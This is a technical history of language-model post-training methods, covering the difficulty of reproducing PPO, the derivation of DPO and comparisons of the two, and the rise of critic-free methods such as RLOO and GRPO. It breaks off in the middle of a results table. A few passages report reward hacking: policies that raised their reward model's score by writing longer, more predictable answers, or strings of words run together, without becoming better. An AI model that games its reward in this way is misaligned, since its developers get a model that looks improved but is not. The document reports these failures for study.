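Having the code was not enough to reproduce OpenAI's results. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) explained that reproduction is hard because small implementation choices can decide whether training is stable, answers to open-ended instructions are difficult to grade, and each run takes a long time. They therefore went back to summarization, where texts are short and bad ones are easy to recognize.

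Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reports that OpenAI's own 2019 code had also become hard to run. Part of OpenAI's dataset was corrupted or lost. The code relied on an old version of the TensorFlow library that did not work with newer GPUs, and it ran out of memory on most of the older ones. It could run only on a type of machine with eight 32 GB GPUs, which only Amazon rented out, for about $31 an hour. Each summarization run took almost four days and cost roughly $3,000.

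Hugging Face's researchers matched OpenAI's training curves very closely on the two style tasks. They gave up on summarization, which they called "time-consuming and brittle". The reward rose, but they could not get their model to copy selectively from the source as OpenAI's had.

A rising reward was an unreliable sign of better answers in other projects too. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023), a study from Fudan University and ByteDance, trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with a plain version of PPO. The training loss settled and the reward rose, but human evaluators and GPT-4 found no matching improvement in the answers. The policy had found patterns that earned high scores, and its answers had become longer and more predictable. Zheng and colleagues recommended monitoring response length, predictability and KL divergence, because these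 gave earlier warning of a collapse than the reward did.

The reward model's accuracy did not reliably predict PPO's results either. Accuracy was close to its final value after 200 of 1,000 training steps, but Zheng and colleagues got unsatisfactory results when they ran PPO with the 200-step reward model. A developer could therefore see normal metrics at each stage and still end up with a bad model.

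### Four details that changed the results

**The constant in the optimizer.** PPO computes the direction of each update, and a general-purpose algorithm called Adam turns it into changes in the weights. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a measure of that gradient's usual size, plus a small constant $\epsilon$ that keeps the division from blowing up. OpenAI had used TensorFlow, whereas nearly all later work uses PyTorch, and the two apply the constant differently. At training step $t$, the amount they effectively add is

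$$\text{TensorFlow: } \epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{PyTorch: } \epsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}$$

where $\beta_2$ is usually 0.999. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.00001 in both, PyTorch adds about 0.0000003 at the first step, some 30 times less than TensorFlow. After 1,000 steps it adds about 0.000008, and the difference is almost gone. The same setting therefore produces larger updates in PyTorch at the start of training, when the policy is closest to the model the developer wants to preserve.

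Hugging Face measured the effect by feeding identical responses and rewards to each version and comparing the policies after two passes.

| After two passes | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Approximate KL from the starting policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |

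With PyTorch's Adam, at least one token had become 1.8 times as likely, and the policy had moved about six times as far. This had little effect on the final performance of the smallest GPT-2. On the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the divergence from the original model spiked, reaching 17.5 in one run against a target of 6, and nothing in the 2019 paper hinted at this problem.

A reward model outputs a score at every token, but training adjusts only the score at the end-of-text token, so the others are meaningless. In one summary that Huang and colleagues display, the scores at ordinary tokens range from −7.04 to 0.24, and the valid score, at the end-of-text token, is 0.65. If the policy reaches the length limit without ending its summary, there is no valid score. OpenAI's 2019 code gave a fixed reward of −1 to responses that did not finish properly, and Huang and colleagues did the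 same. This penalty also teaches the policy to finish within the limit.

A policy must be able to end its responses before PPO begins, and a common shortcut prevents it from learning this. Training programs pad short texts to a standard length with a padding token, which the loss ignores. Many developers use the end-of-sequence token for padding, so the loss ignores that token too. Huang and colleagues found that models trained this way often kept generating text without stopping. The example in the documentation for TRL's original PPO trainer uses this shortcut, though the harm occurs during supervised fine-tuning rather than PPO.

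**The strength of the KL penalty.** Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.05 and found it critical. Capping rewards and advantages kept their training stable for a while, but the metrics still drifted toward collapse. Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus gave lasting stability, and the entropy bonus was much harder to tune.

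The two findings may both be right, since Anthropic's final assistant was much larger and the coefficients depend on each reward model's scale. But a developer who copied Anthropic's published setting for a 7-billion-parameter model would probably have gotten poor results.

Huang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. They kept OpenAI's 2020 settings, except that they used one learning rate for all three stages. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time.

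Two of the smallest models failed. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, which at a coefficient of 0.05 lowered their reward by about 2.5 and 4.3 points, but they still ended with a higher total reward than the other runs. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time, and the team found that the summaries contained long strings of words without spaces.

PPO had successfully optimized the reward in this case, but the reward itself was probably flawed. The 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 percent of summary pairs, compared with 73 and 77 percent for the larger models on the same pairs. Developers with little hardware tend to train small models, so many of them probably used PPO in the conditions where it was most likely to fail.

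Zheng and colleagues combined the choices that worked best for them into a version they called PPO-max, which ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. It used the KL penalty, normalized and clipped the rewards, and trained the critic for a while before the policy began to change. On English prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, raters preferred the PPO-max model 62 percent of the time and the supervised model 5 percent, with ties making up the rest. The gap for ordinary helpfulness was narrower, at 44 to 30 percent. Zheng and colleagues said they had aimed for stability more than performance. Like Huang and colleagues, they did not test another reinforcement learning algorithm, so the two studies show how to make PPO work but not whether it was worth the effort.

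### A new trainer, then the experimental module

TRL's maintainers used the reproduction work to replace their PPO program. They deprecated the original in version 0.11, released in 2024, and announced that they would remove it in the next version. In the release notes, they said they wanted the library's training programs to work alike, and they did not criticize PPO's results.

According to Hugging Face's current manual, also titled *PPO Trainer*, the new program follows the study by Huang and colleagues. The table compares the two.

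| | Original program | Rewritten program |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Extra output on the policy network | Separate network |
| Source of the reward | Any function that returns a number | A reward model |
| KL penalty | Adjusted toward a target of 6, starting at 0.2 | Fixed at 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000141 | 0.000003 |
| Passes per batch | 4 | 4 |
| Default response length | Set in the user's own code | 53 tokens |

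The rewritten version is closer to what OpenAI did in 2020, and the maintainers tested it on the summarization task at the 1-billion-parameter size. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the PPO model's summaries had a preference rate of 64.7 percent, versus 33.0 percent for the supervised model it started from. This was a single run, but it avoided the failures Huang and colleagues saw at the same size.

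Following OpenAI's 2020 work so closely had drawbacks. The new program's default limit of 53 tokens is the length of the longest reference summary in OpenAI's dataset, which is too short for a chatbot unless the user changes it. The program also requires the reward to come from a neural network, while the old one allowed rule-based rewards. This made TRL's PPO program less suited to automatic checks of math answers and code, which DeepSeek's reasoning models made a popular source of reward a few months later.

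TRL's maintainers moved PPO into the library's experimental module in late 2025. Version 1.0, released on March 31, 2026, formalized the division between stable and experimental code. The stable part includes supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modeling, GRPO and RLOO, a relative of GRPO that also works without a critic. The maintainers promise not to make changes to the stable part that break users' programs without a new major version, but they make no such promise for the experimental part, which still contained PPO in version 1.9.

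*TRL v1.0* judges methods by the ratio of maintenance effort to usage, though it does not explain PPO's place specifically. A method can qualify by being popular or by being easy to maintain. RLOO is easy to maintain because large parts of its code duplicate GRPO's almost line for line. PPO needs a critic, a reward model and the code to train and load them, so it would have to be considerably more popular than RLOO to earn the same status. The next candidates for promotion are KTO, a method related to DPO, and several programs that train one model to imitate another, but not PPO.

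### Three centers of gravity

The maintainers explain why they arranged the library this way by describing three periods of post-training. In their account, PPO first made it look standard to train with a learned reward model and sampled responses. DPO and related methods then showed that developers could train on preferences without a reward model, a critic or any sampling. GRPO and similar methods brought sampling back, but the reward now often came from a program that checks the answer.

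Software built around the original kind of reward model would have become obsolete twice, so the maintainers chose to minimize shared structure and accept duplicated code.

Hugging Face's tutorials and projects followed the same timeline, which also resembles Meta's. Hugging Face published a guide to training LLaMA with RLHF in April 2023 and a guide to training Llama 2 with DPO that August, then announced an open reproduction of DeepSeek's reasoning model in January 2025.

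*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. It reviews 14 training libraries for tools that help keep reinforcement learning running reliably, and finds tools for managing automatic checks in TRL and veRL. It lists no tools for managing rewards of any kind in the older trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat.

The three-part history describes the libraries better than it describes the algorithms. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective, so the third stage is mathematically a partial return to the first. For a library maintainer, however, GRPO is a different program because it loads different networks and gets its reward from a different source.

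### Support and use

PPO remained available in open-source software after TRL's decision. In the same announcement, Hugging Face compared TRL with eight other libraries. One of them, Tinker, provides only building blocks. The table shows the reinforcement learning methods that the other seven offered in March 2026 and each library's monthly downloads from the Python Package Index.

| Library | Reinforcement learning methods | Downloads per month |
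|---|---|---|
| TRL | PPO (experimental), GRPO, RLOO and others | 3.0 million |
| torchtune | PPO, with GRPO in development | 370,900 |
| veRL | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | 101,600 |
| LLaMA-Factory | PPO only, using TRL's code | 25,600 |
| OpenRLHF | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | 3,600 |
| OAT | PPO, GRPO and an online form of DPO | 218 |
| PRIME-RL | Methods in the style of GRPO | not available |
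| PipelineRL | GRPO | not available |

Six of the eight libraries include PPO, and it is the only reinforcement learning method in LLaMA-Factory. PPO is nominally about as widely available as GRPO.

Availability is weak evidence of use, however, because code stays in a library long after people stop running it. TRL still includes a general tool for judging model outputs that, according to its maintainers, was never really used. Torchtune, one of the two libraries whose only finished method is PPO, had not had a release for 11 months. The download figures count installations of a whole library for any purpose, including supervised fine-tuning, and they miss anyone who copies the code directly. OpenRLHF's 9,200 GitHub stars, which developers use to bookmark projects, suggest a larger following than its 3,600 monthly downloads do.

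Demotion in TRL is also weak evidence that PPO is disappearing. TRL's rule weighs usage against maintenance effort, so a method can lose its place because it takes a lot of work to maintain. TRL is also mainly for simple setups, and a developer who wanted to run PPO on a very large model would more likely choose veRL or OpenRLHF, where it remains a regular option. The large laboratories mostly write their own software, which these figures do not cover.

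A method's status in a library affects what people try next. The opening sentence of TRL's documentation mentions supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO and reward modeling, but not PPO. Of the six online methods listed further down the page, PPO is the only one that can't use vLLM for fast generation. A newcomer who compares PPO with GRPO in TRL will therefore probably find PPO slower for a reason unrelated to the algorithm.

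## Direct preference optimization, 2023 and 2024

Open-source developers who could not get PPO to work reliably gained another option in May 2023. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trained language models on preference pairs with a single loss function. Their method, DPO, needs no separate reward model and no critic, and the policy generates no text during training. The Stanford team derived it from the same objective that PPO maximizes, so in theory the two methods have the same best solution. Over the next year, researchers disagreed about whether they also produce equally good models. (Skipping the reward model was not entirely new. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, had done so a few months earlier, mainly for simulated robots.)

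### From PPO's objective to a classification loss

In RLHF, PPO looks for the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

This problem has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues had used in 2019 to measure how far PPO fell short:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

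The normalizing term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. To see why no policy does better, solve the formula for $r$ and put the result into the objective. For any policy $\pi$, the objective then equals

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

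Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every response the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by reversing the question. Instead of looking for the best policy for a given reward, they asked which reward would make a given policy the best one. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

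The unknown term is still there, but it disappears when the reward goes into the model of human choice. RLHF assumes that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. The probability of a human choice now depends only on the best policy and the reference model. The last step is to put the policy being trained in the place of $\pi^*$ and adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible:

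$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)$$

This is the loss that OpenAI used to train its reward models, with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that are more likely under $\pi$ than under the reference model and negative for less likely ones.

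### One preference pair

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the team's usual value, and training has been running for a while. The table gives the natural logarithm of each response's probability, which is a large negative number because that probability is the product of many token probabilities.

| Response | Reference model | Policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −60 | −58 | +2 | +0.2 |
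| Rejected | −50 | −53 | −3 | −0.3 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.5, so the policy, treated as a reward model, gives the human's choice a probability of $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62 percent, and the loss is 0.47. At the start of training, the policy was identical to the reference model, so the probability was 50 percent and the loss was 0.69.

The next update raises the preferred response's log probability and lowers the rejected one's. Its size is proportional to the probability the policy gives to the wrong choice, which has fallen from 50 to 38 percent. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly therefore have less and less effect. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss without this weighting, the summarization model repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

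The policy in the example still assigns the rejected response a far higher probability than the preferred one (log-probabilities of −53 and −58). This is expected because the loss measures only changes relative to the reference model, which already gave the rejected response a higher probability. The loss would be the same if the preferred response had fallen by 3 and the rejected one by 8. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making the preferred response less probable.

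### What disappears, and what the derivation assumes

DPO drops the separate reward model, the critic, the advantages, the clip and the rollouts. It keeps the supervised model as a starting point, the preference pairs, the reference model and the coefficient $\beta$. By the earlier count for a 6.7-billion-parameter model, the policy and reference model together take about 134 GB of memory, half as much as PPO's four networks. Because the responses never change, a program can compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training, and then unload that model.

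Rafailov and colleagues also saw DPO as more stable than PPO. In their analysis, PPO's updates are noisy without a baseline that serves the same function as $Z(x)$. The critic provides this baseline but is hard to train, and DPO doesn't need a baseline.

DPO's equivalence with PPO assumes that the reference model gives every possible response a probability above zero. Otherwise, the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has no finite value for some responses, and some rewards have no matching policy. The derivation also assumes that the policy can take any form, but a real network has a limited form and learns from a limited set of pairs, which give no direct information about the many responses that nobody compared. PPO has the same problem when its reward model scores an unfamiliar response, but it samples such responses during training and applies the KL penalty to them, whereas DPO trains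 only on the responses in its dataset.

### The Stanford experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and several simpler methods on three tasks.

| Task | Policy | Preference data | PPO baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a movie review in a positive tone | GPT-2 large | 25,000 review openings, six pairs each, labeled by a sentiment classifier | Public code and a tuned version, both learning from the classifier's true scores, and the tuned version also with a learned reward model |
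| Summarize a Reddit post | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | The human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 project | PPO with a learned reward model |
| Answer a user's message | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 170,000 of Anthropic's dialogues | A public model that never beat untuned Pythia |

The sentiment task let the team measure the true reward and KL divergence of every policy. In 22 training runs with different settings, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO learned from the classifier's true scores. Errors in a learned reward model therefore cannot explain the gap. The PPO runs failed to find the best available policy, as Ziegler and colleagues' shorter runs did on a similar task in 2019.

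For summaries, GPT-4 compared each model's output with the summary that the Reddit user had written. DPO won 61 percent of the time and PPO 57 percent, both with the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, set to zero. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate fell to that of the untuned model, while DPO's fell much less. People who compared the two directly preferred DPO's summaries 58 percent of the time, in a sample of 272 with a margin of error of about six points. When GPT-4 made the same comparison, DPO won 54 percent of the time if the prompt asked for concise summaries and 47 percent if it didn't. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 percent of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26 percent.

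The PPO summarization model looks weak compared with those from other projects. At a similar size, OpenAI's PPO summaries had beaten the human-written ones about 70 percent of the time, and those of Huang and colleagues later won nearly 80 percent. The judges differed, so the win rates aren't exactly comparable, but 57 percent from a 6-billion-parameter model suggests that a better-tuned PPO would have closed the four-point gap.

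The dialogue task had no working PPO baseline. The team tried a PPO-trained model published with the trlX library but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia model. They used best-of-128 instead, which they considered a rough stand-in for PPO because it optimizes the same kind of reward. DPO performed about as well as best-of-128 or better, while generating one answer per question instead of 128. It was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred responses in Anthropic's data, which is good evidence that DPO works but not that it beats PPO.

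Rafailov and colleagues noted that they had barely tuned DPO, and that nobody had yet tried it on much larger models.

### Zephyr and Mixtral

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face gave open-source developers a recipe for training a model without human annotation. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses scored by GPT-4. For each prompt, they used the top-scoring response as preferred and one of the other three, chosen at random, as rejected.

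Training Zephyr typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer needed 320 GPU-days of PPO, more than a hundred times as much, though the hardware and task were different. Zephyr's figure also excludes the compute used to generate and score the data.

GPT-4 judged the models on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answer is preferred to an older OpenAI model's.

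| Model | Parameters | Preference training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr before DPO | 7 billion | None | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Zephyr | 7 billion | DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Xwin-LM | 7 billion | PPO | 6.19 | 87.8% |
| Llama 2 chat | 70 billion | Rejection sampling and PPO | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| Xwin-LM | 70 billion | PPO | Not reported | 95.6% |

Zephyr beat Meta's far larger chat model on MT-Bench. On both tests, it also beat the Xwin-LM model of its own size, one of the few open models trained with PPO on AI feedback. But Zephyr was already ahead of Xwin-LM on MT-Bench before DPO, so that comparison is weak evidence about the optimizers. Zephyr's gain over its own supervised stage is better evidence for DPO. Further supervised training on UltraFeedback's top-ranked responses lowered both scores, so the contrast between better and worse responses seems to have mattered.

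After one pass of DPO over the preference pairs, Zephyr ranked them almost perfectly. This normally signals harmful overfitting, but a second and third pass improved its MT-Bench score. Without the supervised stage, DPO failed, and the model never properly learned the format of a conversation. Tunstall and colleagues warned that GPT-4, as a judge, gives higher scores to models trained on its own output and to long answers, even when they are wrong. They had not trained Zephyr for safety, and it sometimes complied with harmful requests.

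It was still unclear whether DPO would work on a 70-billion-parameter model. Within weeks, the nonprofit Ai2 showed that it did by training Tülu 2 at that size. Mistral AI used DPO after supervised fine-tuning for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, and *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports that human evaluators ranked the model above GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Gemini Pro and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Much of that probably reflects the strength of the pretrained model, and there was no PPO version for comparison. But developers now had an example of a DPO-trained model that people preferred to well-known commercial assistants, and within months Meta chose DPO for Llama 3.

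### A better PPO

By early 2024, DPO models held many of the top places on academic benchmarks, while OpenAI had named PPO as the method behind ChatGPT. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), mostly at Tsinghua University, tried to explain this mismatch in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They argued that DPO has a weakness that PPO avoids, and that earlier comparisons had used poorly tuned PPO.

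Their theoretical case uses a prompt with three possible answers. The reference model produces each of the first two with probability 0.5 and never produces the third. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which a person preferred answer 1 to answer 2.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
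| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives answer 1 a probability of $a$ and answer 2 a probability of $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is lowest when $b$ is zero, for any positive $a$. Answer 3 does not appear in the loss, so DPO does not penalize the policy for shifting probability to it. PPO can't shift probability there, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives.

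DPO's derivation assumes that the reference model gives every answer some probability. The example breaks this assumption, but language models meet it in practice, so it matters what happens when answer 3 is merely rare. Suppose the reference model gives answer 3 a probability of 0.01 and the other two 0.495 each. The DPO loss still ignores answer 3 and still allows the policy in the table. PPO can now fail too, but only if the reward model is wrong. With $\beta$ at 0.1, PPO's best policy would give answer 3 a probability of 0.9 if the reward model scored it about 0.6 points above answer 1. If the two scores were equal, answer 3 would get only about 2 percent. The original example therefore exaggerates a real difference, which is that PPO's KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes, while DPO's loss covers only the answers in the dataset.

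In a toy experiment by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the training data. The learned reward model also gave such responses rewards that were too high, but the KL penalty kept PPO from shifting toward them.

They then studied what makes PPO work, and the results show how much a baseline can depend on its settings. With batches of 64 responses, PPO made a 34-billion-parameter coding model much worse. The share of introductory problems it solved on APPS, a set of programming exercises, fell from 38.6 percent after supervised training to 18.0 percent. Three changes, added one after another, turned the loss into a gain:

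| Version of PPO | Introductory problems solved |
|---|---|
| Basic, batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| Also rescales the advantages within each batch | 38.1% |
| Also uses much larger batches | 42.3% |
| Also lets the reference model slowly follow the policy | 44.4% |

The first version alone would have suggested that PPO damages coding models. Xu and colleagues also set $\lambda$ to 1, which eliminates bootstrapping.

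### Dialogue and code

Using the improved PPO, Xu and colleagues compared the methods on two dialogue datasets with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and on two programming datasets with the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the current model writes new responses, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains on the result. Meta did something similar in its six rounds for Llama 3.

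| Test | Supervised | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues, score from an independent reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | Not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems solved | 3.9% | Not run | 3.7% | 9.1% |
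| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO's lead over DPO on Anthropic's dialogues was modest. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, a difference that chance could produce. Human raters, four for each pair, had similar preferences, favoring PPO by 45 percent to 29. GPT-4 preferred PPO to iterative DPO by a smaller margin, 36 to 28.

On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, DPO's safety results depended heavily on the starting model and the choice of training pairs. Starting from a model trained on unrelated instructions, DPO produced a model that gave safe answers only 55.4 percent of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses first raised this to 71.8 percent. Also dropping pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8 percent, but made the model less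 helpful. PPO reached 99.5 percent without either step. These results fit the theoretical argument, because DPO did worst when the responses in the dataset were unlike what the model itself would write.

The programming results are the most lopsided. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments and solved nothing, although the supervised model it started from had solved 15 percent. A score of zero looks like a collapse during training, not just an inferior method. The data may have contributed, since the team built DPO's CodeContests pairs from solutions supplied with the dataset. Even for iterative DPO on APPS, they used a supplied solution as the preferred response whenever the model failed to write a correct program. PPO learned only from its own programs, with a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. PPO's advantage also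 grew with model size, and at 7 billion parameters it did no better than supervised training on APPS.

Code also differs from the problem DPO was designed for. Tests give a nearly perfect reward, so the usual worry that PPO will exploit a flawed reward model hardly applies, and turning test results into pairs discards information. The researchers, who favored PPO, also put more work into tuning it than into tuning DPO. They devoted a separate study to PPO, but for DPO they fixed the learning rate and searched only over batch sizes and a few values of $\beta$. The 2023 comparison by DPO's inventors had favored DPO by using a weak PPO.

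### The same loss, online and offline

PPO and DPO are hard to compare fairly because they differ in so many respects. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) isolated one difference, whether the training responses come from the current policy or from a fixed dataset. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, rather than PPO or DPO. IPO is a relative of DPO that moves the gap between the two log ratios toward a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely.

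The researchers trained policies with 770 million parameters on four public preference datasets. They relabeled all the pairs with an 11-billion-parameter model, which they treated as the true human judge. The offline methods trained directly on these pairs. The online methods used the same pairs to train a 770-million-parameter preference model, which then compared new responses written by the policy. Extra labels from the judge therefore could not explain any advantage of the online methods. The researchers measured each policy's win rate against a fixed strong policy at each level of KL divergence from the starting model.

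Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same divergence. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Offline training had the advantage of a search over learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while online training used one fixed configuration.

Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations, one of which was that online training sees a wider variety of responses. They saved everything the online run had generated, shuffled it and trained an offline policy on it. This helped little on three of the datasets but nearly closed the gap on the fourth, which came from a public chatbot-rating site. Replaying the data in its original order reproduced the online result, as expected, because the two runs are then the same computation. The order therefore mattered on most of the datasets,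 because each batch had come from the policy as it was at that point in training.

Even when trained on better data, taken from the finished online policy, an offline policy improved only slightly on its starting point. Training on data from a model close to the starting policy, which imitates the first stage of online training, did help.

The offline policies did well at the task their loss trained them for. When the team used them to predict which of two responses the judge would prefer, they were right 60 to 70 percent of the time. The online policies wrote better responses but predicted correctly less than half the time. The probability of the preferred responses in the dataset fell during every run, most clearly in the offline runs. The loss allows this, as the example with −3 and −8 showed, and Meta added an imitation term to DPO for Llama 3 to counteract it.

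Tang and colleagues used small models and deliberately left compute out of the comparison, an omission that favors the online method. Their result supports training on fresh samples but not PPO in particular, because the online version had no critic and no clipping.

### Quality, cost or a bad baseline

DPO needs far fewer computing resources than PPO. With equal-sized networks, it uses half the memory, and it generates no text during training. Zephyr's developers used it to produce a finished model within hours. It also avoids the tuning that had caused several attempts to reproduce OpenAI's work to fail.

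The evidence for DPO's advantage in quality is weaker. The original paper made three comparisons with PPO. One had no usable PPO model, and another used PPO runs that missed the optimum even with perfect rewards. In the third, on summarization, DPO won by a few points against a PPO model that looks weak beside its predecessors. When Xu and colleagues improved PPO, it outperformed DPO. The early claim that DPO matched or beat PPO therefore largely reflected how well people were running PPO in 2023.

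PPO still isn't the better choice for everyone. On ordinary dialogue, carefully tuned PPO beat DPO by a margin that many developers would give up for a simpler program, and several rounds of DPO on fresh responses recovered part of that margin. On code, where tests could supply the reward, online training was far ahead. Ai2's *Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared the two methods on shared data later in 2024. Evidence from Tang and colleagues suggests that much of PPO's lead came from training on the model's own samples, which other algorithms can do too.

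### One stage among several

DPO has remained in use in 2025 and 2026, but mostly as part of a longer sequence. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey from Nankai University and Huawei, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a shift from single methods to pipelines that combine supervised training, preference optimization and online reinforcement learning. They write that offline preference training mostly adjusts behavior the model can already produce, while supervised examples, and sometimes strongly guided reinforcement learning, can add behavior it would rarely reach unaided. They propose this as a way to organize the field and did not test it experimentally, but it agrees with Xu and colleagues' programming results, where DPO taught the models nothing beyond what they had learned from supervised training.

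DPO seems most useful for qualities that are hard to check automatically but easy to express as preferences, such as tone, format and the choice between two acceptable answers. A developer can train on these preferences in a few hours. Llama 4's light final round of DPO, after online reinforcement learning, is consistent with this use.

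## DeepSeek's GRPO and the reasoning models that followed, 2024 to 2026

DPO dropped both PPO's critic and its fresh samples, and Tang and colleagues' experiments suggest that losing the samples hurt quality. In February 2024, two groups proposed dropping only the critic. A group at the AI company Cohere made the general argument, and a group at DeepSeek proposed GRPO, which spread widely after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025.

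### The case for dropping the critic

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that PPO solves a problem language models seldom have. Reinforcement learning researchers had usually trained networks from random weights, where one large, noisy update can ruin a policy. PPO therefore clips its updates and uses a critic that reduces noise but adds some bias. A fine-tuned language model is already competent and puts most of its probability on a few plausible next tokens, so its updates are less likely to ruin it.

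The Cohere team tested this by using PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dialogues, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with each increase in $\lambda$, and the best setting, 1, involves no bootstrapping. Removing the clip did no harm and may have helped slightly. The clip had affected the loss less than 5 percent of the time on average, which fits the 1 to 2 percent of tokens that Nakano and colleagues had reported for WebGPT.

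Without bootstrapping, the critic only supplies a baseline, and there are cheaper ways to get one. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, can treat a whole response as a single action and raise or lower its probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. The baseline can be as simple as the average of all rewards so far. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

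$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Suppose a model answers a math question four times and gets it right once. The right answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The right answer has a baseline of 0, so its advantage is 1. Each wrong answer has a baseline of 1/3, so its advantage is −1/3.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on OpenAI's summarization data and Anthropic's dialogues. They measured how often GPT-4 rated each model's output above a reference text from the dataset.

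| Method | Critic | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogues, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogues, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
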